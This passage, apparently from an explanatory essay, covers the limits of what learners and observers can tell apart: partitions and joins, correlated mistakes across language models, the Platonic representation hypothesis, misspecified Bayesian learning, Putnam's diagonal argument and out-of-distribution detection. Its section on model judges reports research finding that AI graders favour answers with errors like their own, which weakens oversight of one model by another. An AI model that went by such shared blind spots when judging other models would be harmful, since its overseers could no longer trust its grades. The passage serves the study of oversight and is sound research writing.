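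Mathematical work supports this conclusion. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that different prompts produce different internal numbers in a standard language model, and gives a method for recovering the exact prompt from those numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output probabilities. The result holds "almost surely", meaning that exceptions have probability zero when the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution. It also assumes that the network's numbers are infinitely precise. Real computers round them, which could make two very long prompts indistinguishable if they differ in only one letter, the same difficulty as in PARITY.

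A model that finds only two r's in "strawberry" can still copy the word correctly, and would copy the misspelling "strawbery" differently. It has the information but fails to use it, so the miscount is not a blind spot in Mahran's sense. The partition argument does not rule out the model discovering its own mistake, for example by spelling out the word and comparing the new count with the old one. Much the same applies to errors in arithmetic and logic, where the prompt contains everything the model needs. Experiments, including tests of introspection, are needed to show whether models actually notice these errors.

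Blind spots can arise before the prompt reaches the model. If a program shortens a long document to fit the model's maximum input, two documents that differ only in the missing part become the same prompt. An image encoder can likewise give two different photographs the same encoding. A written description can also omit what matters. Suppose two patients have identical medical notes, but only one looks pale. A model that receives only the notes cannot tell the patients apart, however capable it is. A nurse might solve this problem by adding a sentence about the patient's paleness to the notes.

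In a borderline case, a model might answer "yes" with probability 0.70 to one input and 0.71 to another. It technically distinguishes them, but an outsider would need thousands of repeated answers to notice. Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to such small differences.

### When a second observer helps

A second observer looks at the same four cards but can only tell warm colours from cool ones.

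| Card | First observer | Second observer | Both reports together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | light | warm | light and warm |
| Sky blue | light | cool | light and cool |
| Maroon | dark | warm | dark and warm |
| Navy | dark | cool | dark and cool |

Each observer sees only two classes, but together they can identify all four cards. Their combined partition is the *join*, in which two inputs share a class only if they share one for every observer. Adding an observer therefore lets a group tell more inputs apart if and only if the new observer separates at least one pair that nobody in the group already separates.

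By this criterion, a hundred more observers who see only light and dark would add nothing. Similarly, asking the same model a question repeatedly and averaging its answers may reduce random errors, but it does not reveal any new differences. For these four cards, even someone with perfect colour vision would add nothing to the pair in the table.

A second observer can be useful even if it is faulty. In an example adapted from Mahran, a judge grades worked solutions by reading only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning may be valid or flawed, so there are 20 kinds of solution, which the judge sorts into 10 classes. A second reader checks the reasoning but misreads every 8 as a 3. This reader is worse than the judge at telling answers apart, but together they can separate all 20 kinds.

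The benefit depends on someone receiving both reports. If the two readers only vote on whether a solution deserves a pass, the vote may hide what each of them saw. Logicians use the term *distributed knowledge* for what a group would know if its members pooled everything they knew, and a group can have it even when no member does.

The first observer can check that the second sees a difference by playing a game that cryptographers use to explain a type of proof. The first observer holds the yellow card in one hand and the sky-blue card in the other, puts both hands behind their back, either swaps the cards or leaves them, and shows them again. The second observer then says whether the cards have changed places. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Ten correct answers are therefore strong evidence that there is a difference the first observer cannot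 see, but not that the difference matters. If the second observer calls one card "warm" and the other "cool", the first cannot check that the names are the right way round.

A system can also learn from outside feedback where its blind spots are likely to be. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator whose description of the world is incomplete. An outside "oracle" demonstrated good behaviour or corrected the agent, and a separate model learned to predict the agent's blind spots from this feedback. The agent could then avoid serious mistakes while asking the oracle for help much less often.

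For example, suppose the simulator does not represent ice on the road. The oracle corrects the agent at one bend on some days but not others, so the model can learn that this bend is risky. If its input also leaves out ice, the model cannot tell whether the bend is icy today, so it can only suggest asking someone who can see the road.

### Tools as added observers

A tool can serve as the second observer. If the system is only the language model, the tool's result is another input, but if the system also includes the tool, the tool can refine the system's partition.

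The join criterion covers only what observers can distinguish, but an observer can also help by making better use of a distinction. A language model that can copy its prompt already separates every string, so by this criterion a letter-counting program adds nothing, even though in practice it corrects wrong answers. The criterion is more useful when applied to one kind of response. If the model's immediate answer to how many r's a word contains is "two" for both "strawberry" and "strawbery", that answer doesn't separate the two strings, but the program's counts of three and two do.

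How the text reaches the program also matters. If the model has to copy a long string into the program, it may make the kinds of mistakes language models made with shuffled mock Latin, and the program will accurately count the letters in the wrong string. A program that opens the original file avoids these copying mistakes.

When a photograph is shrunk to fit a model's encoder, details can disappear. A tool that crops the original and passes the crop to the model at full resolution can recover them. Enlarging part of the shrunken version cannot, because the details are already gone.

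A model may not call a tool when it needs one, because it has no sign that it has a blind spot. Developers can partly avoid this with a fixed rule, such as always counting letters with a program or examining every photograph in pieces. The rule works even if the model never recognises its blind spot, but someone has to anticipate which kinds of task need it.

Tools have blind spots too. A program that counts only lower-case r's finds one in "are" and one in "Rare", although "Rare" has two. It will make the same mistake every time, so running it again will not reveal the problem.

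### Do other models make different mistakes?

Another language model is an easy observer to add, and developers often use one model as a "judge" to grade another's answers. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models' mistakes differ.

Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. Goel and colleagues therefore compared the observed agreement with what they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

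similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so they agree by chance on about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity score is about 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

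In one experiment, nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

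Goel and colleagues also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Switching from transformers to the Mamba architecture did not seem to prevent this.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

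| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and architecture. When a model judges another model's answers, it accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and rejects a right answer if it would have given a different one. In the experiments, judges therefore overestimated models weaker than themselves and underestimated stronger ones.

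In a simulated labour market, Kim and colleagues gave each firm a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. Five or six firms choosing that way would have left about 20% without an interview. This comparison overstates the effect of shared mistakes, because some firms could be given the same model and every firm should reject a clearly unsuitable applicant.

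The leaderboard figures also need caution. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even very different observers would agree more often than if they answered at random. If the answer key is wrong, good models may agree on the right answer and have it counted as a shared mistake. Shared mistakes also do not prove that models have the same partition, since a language model can separate two questions and still get both wrong. Both studies appeared in the first half of 2025, so they do not measure current models directly.

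A less capable model can still improve a more capable one. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones already trained on the task. Averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gains tended to be larger when the two models' mistakes differed more. They also looked at questions that the small model got right but a version of the large model trained on the true answers got wrong. After training on the small model's answers, the large model got 42.2% of these right, which the researchers attribute to knowledge that only the small model had.

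### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Models may be growing more similar because they are all approaching the same correct description of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this comparison, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the networks are recovering the world that casts them.

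Huh and colleagues' main test compares vision models with language models, using captioned pictures. For a photograph of a red car, a vision model picks out the ten most similar photographs in a collection, and a language model picks out the ten captions most similar to the car's caption. If three of these captions belong to photographs that the vision model picked, the score is 0.3. The average score over 1,024 picture-caption pairs from Wikipedia was higher for better language models. In a separate test of 78 vision models, the more capable ones also resembled one another more.

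Huh and colleagues offer several reasons why this might happen. Every additional task rules out some ways of representing the data, so models that can do many tasks have fewer options left. Larger networks can also represent more functions, so they are more likely to include the best solution. Huh and colleagues accept that different sensors may set a limit. Touch can reveal the shape of an object, for example, but not its colour.

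Two studies from 2026 found problems with the evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 40 layers each allow 1,600 comparisons, so the best score can be high by chance. Wide networks, which use more numbers to represent each input, also get higher scores on some measures.

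To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then recalculated the scores. They counted only the similarity above the level in the shuffled data. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs disappeared, but vision and language models still placed some of the same inputs near each other.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even this agreement is mostly coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be other vehicles, because nothing closer is there. In a much larger collection, a vision model may find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions that mention the same make. When the researchers increased the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the average overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision models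 and those in language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement. Vision and language models still agreed when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection, which shows that they share broad categories.

Agreement between vision and language models improved as captions became longer and more detailed, but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models or two language models. The 2024 results had predicted that stronger language models would come closer to the vision model. Among newer models, this trend no longer held across tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly continued on two tests of everyday language.

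Koepke and colleagues compare the result to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the world as a particular organism perceives it. A tick responds to warmth and a bat to echoes, so their worlds only partly overlap. On this view, a vision model would be a more promising second observer for a language model than another language model would.

But none of these scores can show which observer to add, because they average over many inputs, while the join criterion depends on individual pairs. Two image encoders can agree well on average even though one separates pictures that the other represents almost identically, as happened with the CLIP-blind pairs. Two encodings can also arrange the same inputs very differently without either losing information, and then neither adds a distinction that the other lacks.

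### Shared truth or shared blind spots

One of two possible explanations for the remaining convergence is that models become alike because they are learning what the world is really like. If so, agreement between them is evidence that they are right, as it is when scientists reach the same result independently. Another model would then add little, because the existing models would already have learned most of what it could show.

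But models also resemble each other because they learn from overlapping internet data with similar objectives. Two observers who see only light and dark would agree about all four cards and get a perfect similarity score, but their agreement would not show whether yellow differs from sky blue.

Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the *disjunction problem*. An internal state that responds to both yellow and sky-blue cards might stand for "light" or for "yellow or sky blue". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores based on correlations cannot settle such questions, so supporters of the Platonic hypothesis risk mistaking accidental correlations for a shared picture of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models represent data in similar ways but rejects the Platonic explanation. One of its objections is that the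 supposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events in the world, is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers still do not agree on what the endpoint would be.

Models may agree because they have learned the same truths or because they share blind spots. Mistakes are better evidence than similarity scores for deciding between these explanations, because both fit agreement on correct answers, but shared truth does not fit agreement on wrong ones. Kim and colleagues' results therefore support shared blind spots, or at least shared habits of error, except where the answer key was wrong. The broad categories that vision and language models have in common are better evidence for shared truth, since some of the vision models never trained on text. This evidence is still not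 fully independent, because people decide both what to photograph and what to write about.

To decide a particular case, someone has to compare the models' shared answer with something outside the group, such as a measurement or an experiment. The instrument or person doing the checking also has a partition, and only an observer with a finer one could show which distinctions it misses. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a series of ever sharper observers must end with one that can tell them all apart. But as Mahran points out, no observer could establish from its own perceptions that it was the last.

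## Prediction errors: what a learner can infer about its own assumptions

A learner that predicts a sequence of events regularly receives outside measurements, because an outcome soon follows each prediction. Its errors can therefore provide evidence against its frame that its own reports would never provide. Whether the learner can use this evidence depends on the hypotheses it started with.

### Twenty alternating tosses

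Suppose a learner watches a coin and assumes that the tosses are independent, with a fixed but unknown chance of heads, θ. At first it treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each toss it applies Bayes's rule, which raises the probability of the values that predicted the outcome well and lowers the rest. After *r* heads in *n* tosses, its forecast of heads on the next toss is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The coin then alternates between heads and tails for 20 tosses, starting with heads.

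| Toss | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | heads |
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | tails |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | heads |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | tails |
| 19 | 9 of 18 | 1/2 | heads |
| 20 | 10 of 19 | 11/21 | tails |

The learner never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half. Its total loss is 21.9 bits, calculated as in next-token prediction but with base-2 logarithms. Forecasting one half every time would have given a loss of 20 bits. The learner's estimate settles at one half and its forecasts never improve, because no value of θ makes the next toss depend on the last one. This makes it a *misspecified model*.

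Counting the switches between heads and tails reveals the failure. With a fair coin, each of the 19 neighbouring pairs has an even chance of being a switch, so the probability of 19 switches is 1/2¹⁹, or 1 in 524,288. The number of heads does not reveal it, because 10 in 20 is the most likely result for a fair coin. The low probability of this exact sequence does not reveal it either, because all sequences of 20 fair tosses are equally improbable.

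The learner cannot use the switches. Under its assumptions, the probability of the data is θ^*r*(1 − θ)^(*n*−*r*), which depends on the number of heads but not on their order. All 184,756 sequences of 20 tosses with 10 heads leave it with the same beliefs, so the check on switches has to come from outside its hypotheses.

### What a wrong model converges to

More data of the same kind would not help. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a misspecified Bayesian learner's beliefs end up confined to a particular set of its hypotheses. These are the ones closest to the real process by a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence, a result that Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended to models with infinitely many parameters. The divergence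 *d*(θ) is the average extra loss per observation from using θ instead of the true probabilities. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the approximate result for large *n*:

probability of θ after *n* observations ≈ initial probability of θ × exp(−*n*(*d*(θ) − *d**)),

where *d** is the smallest divergence that any of the hypotheses achieves.

For the alternating coin, the closest hypothesis is θ = 0.5. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the probability of θ = 0.6, relative to θ = 0.5, by (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96. After 20 tosses this ratio has fallen to about two thirds of its starting value, and after 1,000 to roughly a billionth. The learner thus becomes almost certain that θ = 0.5, even though the model is wrong for every value of θ.

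Berk also showed that the learner's beliefs may never settle. Suppose the learner allows only θ = 1/4 and θ = 3/4. On the alternating sequence, it gives 3/4 a probability of 75% after every head and 50% after every tail, forever. A fair coin produces larger swings. A lead of ten heads makes the odds 59,049 to 1 in favour of 3/4, and a later lead of ten tails makes the odds equally high for 1/4.

How much harm this does depends on the question. The original learner is right about the long-run share of heads, but that doesn't help it predict the next toss. Gelman and Shalizi describe the same range in applied statistics, where a wrong model can have anything from no effect to a profound one.

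A learner can't fix this just by adding a hypothesis that means "none of the above", because Bayes's rule requires a probability for the next toss under each hypothesis, and "something else is going on" doesn't imply one. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if somebody could supply that probability, using it would generally change the learner's other conclusions substantially.

### Why the learner expects to be well calibrated

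A forecaster is *well calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a Bayesian forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

The theorem covers far more than ordinary calibration. It applies to any rule for selecting days that uses only information available before each day's outcome, such as "days after a rainy day". If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the gap between the share of rainy days and the average forecast on those days shrinking to zero. This is because, by the forecaster's own probabilities, every forecast has an expected error of zero whatever happened before, so positive and negative errors should average out over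 time.

The coin learner looks well calibrated over all 20 tosses. Its average forecast of heads was 53%, and heads came up 50% of the time. If we select only the ten tosses that followed heads, its average forecast was 56%, but none came up heads. Dawid uses the same selection to expose a model that wrongly assumes independence.

Such a discrepancy doesn't give the learner a reason to change its model. Dawid's example is a forecaster whose median temperatures turn out too low on 80% of days. According to the forecaster's probabilities, this was an extraordinary coincidence, and the chance that tomorrow's temperature will exceed the median forecast is still one half. Adjusting future forecasts to correct for past errors would be sensible, but it would break *coherence*, the requirement that all the forecasts follow from a single consistent set of probabilities. *On the Truth-Convergence of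 Open-Minded Bayesianism* concludes more generally that the standard account leaves Bayesian learners no room to readjust starting assumptions that begin to look faulty.

Dawid recommends giving up coherence when this happens. Doctors who use a diagnostic program will modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality, and he thinks forecasters should be just as willing to revise or abandon their own probabilities. He admits that nothing guarantees better forecasts afterwards.

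In a published comment on the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane found the theorem less troubling because it concerns an infinite future, and no finite run of bad forecasts logically contradicts a claim about a limit. Kadane also pointed out that coherence was never meant to ensure accuracy. Someone who is sure that it will rain on all odd-numbered days and no others is coherent. He is right about the logic, but this means that a learner's coherence doesn't show whether its assumptions suit the world.

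Dawid had thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some set of starting probabilities would stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none would. For any forecaster, he defined a world in which the real chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, the chance is 80% whenever the forecast is 30%, and 20% whenever the forecast is 80%.

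### Belot's charge of arrogance

A learner might try to avoid misspecification by giving some probability to every kind of pattern. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that such a learner is still overconfident, because a family of theorems implies that a Bayesian learner must give probability 1 to its beliefs eventually converging on the truth.

Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, presents the argument by asking whether an endless sequence of coin tosses is periodic, meaning that it repeats a fixed block forever. The alternating sequence is periodic, with a block of two. The learner succeeds if the probability it gives to "periodic" eventually reaches the correct side of one half and stays there. It is *open-minded* if, whatever it has seen so far, some further tosses would bring this probability above one half and others would bring it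 below.

Open-mindedness seems reasonable, but it allows someone to construct a sequence that defeats the learner:

1. Add tosses that make the sequence look periodic until the probability is above one half.
2. Add irregular tosses until it is below one half.
3. Go back to step 1.

Each step ends after finitely many tosses because the learner is open-minded. Its opinion therefore changes infinitely often, and it never succeeds. Yet before the first toss, it must assign probability zero to the set of all sequences on which it fails.

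By one mathematical standard, the learner fails on almost all sequences, because those on which it succeeds form a *meagre* set, which topologists regard as negligible. Belot therefore concludes that the convergence theorems commit Bayesians to a kind of arrogance.

Much of the debate is about whether topology is the right standard. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, call Belot's conditions self-defeating because they require extreme opinions about matters such as the long-run frequencies of outcomes. Zaffora Blando points out in *Pride and Probability* that the sequences in which the share of heads approaches one half form a meagre set, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Anyone who treated all meagre sets as improbable would therefore have to expect that a fair coin's share of heads would not approach one half.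 Cisewski and colleagues suggest that modesty should instead mean letting new facts settle disputes between rival opinions. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, object that Cisewski and colleagues criticise conditions Belot does not endorse, and offer a version of his argument that they find more compelling.

Other philosophers accept the complaint and change the theory. Weatherson represents a learner's opinion by a set of probability functions instead of one. Every function in the set may assign probability 1 to its own success without the learner being certain of success. Some such sets are unsatisfactory, though. In one of his examples, the learner sees an unbroken run of the same symbol. Each function eventually favours "periodic", but however long the run gets, some functions still don't, so the learner never becomes confident that the sequence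 is periodic.

Adam Elga, along with Nielsen and Stewart, proposed dropping *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. The convergence theorems depend on this rule. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) replies that the opinions these philosophers call modest are deceptive. Zaffora Blando keeps the standard theory and shows that, for several natural classes of question, convergence to the truth is typical in the topological sense too. However, every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not.

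Belot's argument depends on infinite sequences, so its practical implications are unclear. A plainer consequence of the underlying theorem, undisputed in these replies, is that a standard Bayesian learner's certainty of success follows from its starting assumptions and so cannot count as evidence for them.

### Checking a model without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi think the solution lies outside Bayesian updating. They compare the Bayesian learner to an employee who works within a fixed set of hypotheses, and the statistician to the employer who has to check the results. The main tool is the *posterior predictive check*, in which the statistician uses the fitted model to simulate data and compares the simulated data with the real data.

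To check the coin learner, we draw a value of θ from its final beliefs, simulate 20 independent tosses with that value, count the switches, and repeat this many times. Only about 1 in 728,000 simulations would have 19 switches. This is slightly rarer than with a fair coin because the learner still assigns some probability to biased coins, which switch less often. We can therefore reject the model without having a replacement.

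Gelman and Shalizi describe a study, by Gelman and a colleague, of what happens when American states redraw their legislative districts. The usual model assumed that redrawing shifts one party's advantage by a constant amount. If so, a graph of the advantage after an election against the advantage before it would show two parallel lines, one for states that had redrawn their districts and one for states that had not. In the data, the line was much steeper for states that had kept their districts, so redrawing mainly reduced whatever advantage a party had. The graph showed that the old model was wrong and suggested what to try next.

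Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that statisticians should compare their models with data in this way, but he distrusts a test score on its own. He generated 50 data points around a curve, fitted a straight line, and defined a score for how far the points bent away from it. The straight-line model produced a score at least as high 11.6% of the time, so the test did not reject it. When he added a curvature term and updated as usual, he estimated it at 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, which excludes zero. He also warns that analysts who want to reject a model can keep inventing scores until one leads to rejection.

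He advises adding the suspected pattern to the model and using Bayes's rule to test it. For the coin, we can add a hypothesis in which each toss differs from the previous one with an unknown probability *s*, again starting with all values equally likely. This hypothesis gives the 20 alternating tosses a probability of 1/40, compared with 1/3,879,876 under independence. Even if the learner had started out 99.9% sure of independence, it would now favour the new hypothesis by about 97 to 1. Ordinary updating would have been enough if the learner had not given this hypothesis an initial probability of zero.

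Even with the new hypothesis, the learner misses some patterns. Suppose the coin lands heads, heads, tails, tails, and keeps repeating that sequence. About half the neighbouring pairs are switches, so the estimate of *s* stays close to one half and the learner again predicts no better than chance. The table shows a different count that reveals this pattern.

| Sequence of 20 tosses | Heads | Switches (of 19) | Tosses that differ from the one two places earlier (of 18) |
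|---|---|---|---|
| Average for a fair coin | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Heads, tails, repeated | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Two heads, two tails, repeated | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| Ten tails, then ten heads | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The last row resembles an exercise in the online textbook chapter *Posterior predictive checking*, in which a basketball player misses ten free throws and then makes ten. The original learner estimates one half for all three patterns.

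A program could run thousands of such counts, but it would need to allow for coincidences. If it ran 1,000 checks that each had a 1 in 524,288 chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm would be at most 0.2%, so the alternating coin would still stand out. But the number of possible checks is unlimited, and every sequence fails at least one of them, such as a check for that exact sequence, so somebody has to decide which checks deserve attention. Kruschke suggests that people may do this by Bayesian inference too, using a large stock of patterns they can recognise. If so, a person looking at a graph can go beyond the model's hypotheses but still relies on their own.

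### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that it is impossible to build a universal learning machine, one with so many hypotheses that it would never need a check from outside. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction.

Take any predictor that a computer can run, and build a sequence of tosses as follows:

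1. Run the predictor on the tosses so far, to get its probability of heads.
2. If this is above one half, make the next toss tails. Otherwise, make it heads.
3. Add the new toss to the sequence and go back to step 1.

The predictor never assigns a probability above one half to what happens next, however long it learns. The sequence is also computable, because the program that generates it is the predictor's own program plus one extra instruction. This is a *diagonal argument*, related to the construction Gödel used in logic.

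For the coin learner, the recipe produces the familiar alternating sequence. The first forecast is one half, so the first toss is heads. The next forecast is 2/3, so the second toss is tails, which brings the forecast back to one half, and the tosses keep alternating. This sequence is the worst possible one for the learner, even though any child would notice the pattern.

A second predictor that contains a copy of the first could forecast the sequence perfectly, but the same recipe would produce a new sequence that the second predictor fails to forecast. The same is true of every further predictor we add.

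In the 1960s and 1970s, Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a proposal that seems to escape this argument. It combines the predictions of all possible computer programs, giving a program of *L* bits an initial weight of about 2^(−*L*). If a 50-bit program generates the alternating sequence, the combination gives that whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−50). Its total loss therefore never exceeds 50 bits, however long the sequence runs, whereas the coin learner loses about one bit on every toss. The same reasoning works for every computable sequence, so the combination eventually learns to predict any of them.

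No computer can run this predictor, however, because some programs run forever without producing another symbol, and no general method can identify them. A computer can keep improving its approximation, but it can't compute how large the remaining error is. Putnam's recipe still defines a sequence that the ideal predictor fails to predict, but this sequence is not computable, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee. If we stop the approximation after a fixed time to get usable forecasts, we have an ordinary computable predictor, and the recipe gives a computable sequence that it fails to predict.

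Sterkenburg concludes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that the proposal avoids Putnam's argument in one respect but not in another. A universal learning machine would need a method that can find every computable pattern and that a machine can carry out. *Sterkenburg argues universal method of prediction is impossible*, a summary from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, reports his stronger claim that no other definition can meet both conditions either. He also rejects the idea that the proposal justifies a preference for simple explanations.

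Putnam's argument applies to any neural network that runs on a computer, but it doesn't show how often such a network will meet a sequence that contradicts its predictions at every step. Constructing such a sequence requires access to the predictor, and one rarely arises by chance. The failures are also easy to notice because they occur at every step. The argument does rule out a version of the learner that would never need further revision.

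### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

A neural network in use often gets no feedback about its mistakes. A network that sorts photographs, for example, may get no signal when it mislabels one, so it has no record of errors to check. Developers therefore try to detect *out-of-distribution* inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, before the network gives a confident answer about them.

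Many detectors use the network's internal features, which are the numbers in one of its later layers. They measure how far a new input's features are from those of the training examples, and treat a large distance as a warning. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that this can fail because of *feature collapse*, where the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. The detector is then equally confident about both.

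Suppose a network learns to label photographs of coins "heads" or "tails". If only the heads side has a face, the network may need only one feature, which records whether a face is present. A postage stamp with a portrait would then get the same feature value as the heads side of a coin. The network would answer "heads", and a detector that compares the stamp's features with those of the training coins would find nothing unusual, because the distance between them is zero.

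*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that training can encourage this because a classifier that discards much of its input may do better on the training data. *Probabilistic Skip Connections* examines the problem through *neural collapse*, the tendency of trained classifiers to give all inputs of one class nearly identical features. This removes the variation that a detector needs, even though it looks like success for a classifier.

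One repair is to train the network under a constraint on its features *h*(*x*):

*a* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *b* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

Here ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between two inputs, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. The left-hand side keeps different inputs from getting identical features, and the right-hand side stops tiny input changes from having huge effects. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tested a network with this kind of regularisation. Some unfamiliar inputs scored as typical as familiar ones without it, but the two sets of scores did not overlap once it was added. This rules out collapse between the inputs tested, but not between others. The constraint also depends on how we measure distance. A stamp differs from a coin in many pixels, but a forged coin with one wrong letter differs from a real one in very few, so the two coins can have almost the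 same features.

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measures neural collapse to find an earlier layer that still varies with the input, then bases the detector on that layer without retraining the network. This can work when a difference between inputs disappears late in the network, but not when the input encoding has already removed it.

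Even a network with perfect features has a more basic problem, because its training data contain no examples of what it should reject. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied when a detector can learn to reject such inputs. Roughly, learning succeeds if, with enough training examples, the detector's error gets as close as we like to the lowest error possible with the available hypotheses. Fang and colleagues found a necessary condition for this and used it to prove that in several settings no algorithm can succeed.

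Suppose a coin detector measures only width, and all the coins in its training data are between 20 and 25 millimetres wide. If the unfamiliar objects it will meet are buttons 40 millimetres wide, the best rule is to accept everything from 20 to 25 millimetres. If most of the objects it will meet are instead buttons between 20 and 21 millimetres wide, the best rule rejects that range. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method of learning from them can find the best rule in each.

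Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions for their impossibility results may not hold in practice. For example, the problem with the buttons doesn't arise if the unfamiliar objects are always far from the familiar ones. Successful detection therefore depends on an assumption about inputs the system has never seen.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more optimistic results by using a weaker definition of learnability. *Uniform* learnability requires a single number of training examples to be enough for every problem of a given kind, while *non-uniform* learnability lets the number depend on the problem. Several cases that are impossible under the uniform definition become possible under the non-uniform one, and the paper provides algorithms for them. But a system that doesn't know which problem it faces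 may not know how many examples it needs, so it could have a good detector without being able to tell that it does. Similarly, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program.

Detectors that judge one input at a time would also miss the coin learner's failure, because every toss still came up heads or tails and only the order was unusual.

### Which distinction is missing

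A check that detects an error may not identify its cause. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of physics around 1900. Physicists knew from the orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect and other puzzles that Newtonian physics could not be completely right, but they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Earlier, astronomers had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but there was no such planet, and the error was in Newton's law of gravity.

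The 19 switches are just as ambiguous. They show that the tosses are not independent, but at least two rules fit them perfectly. Either each toss is the opposite of the previous one, or odd-numbered tosses land heads and even-numbered ones land tails. The learner must remember the last outcome to use the first rule and keep track of the toss number to use the second. If the learner had both hypotheses, a million more alternating tosses would not change their relative probability, because both predict every one of those tosses with certainty.

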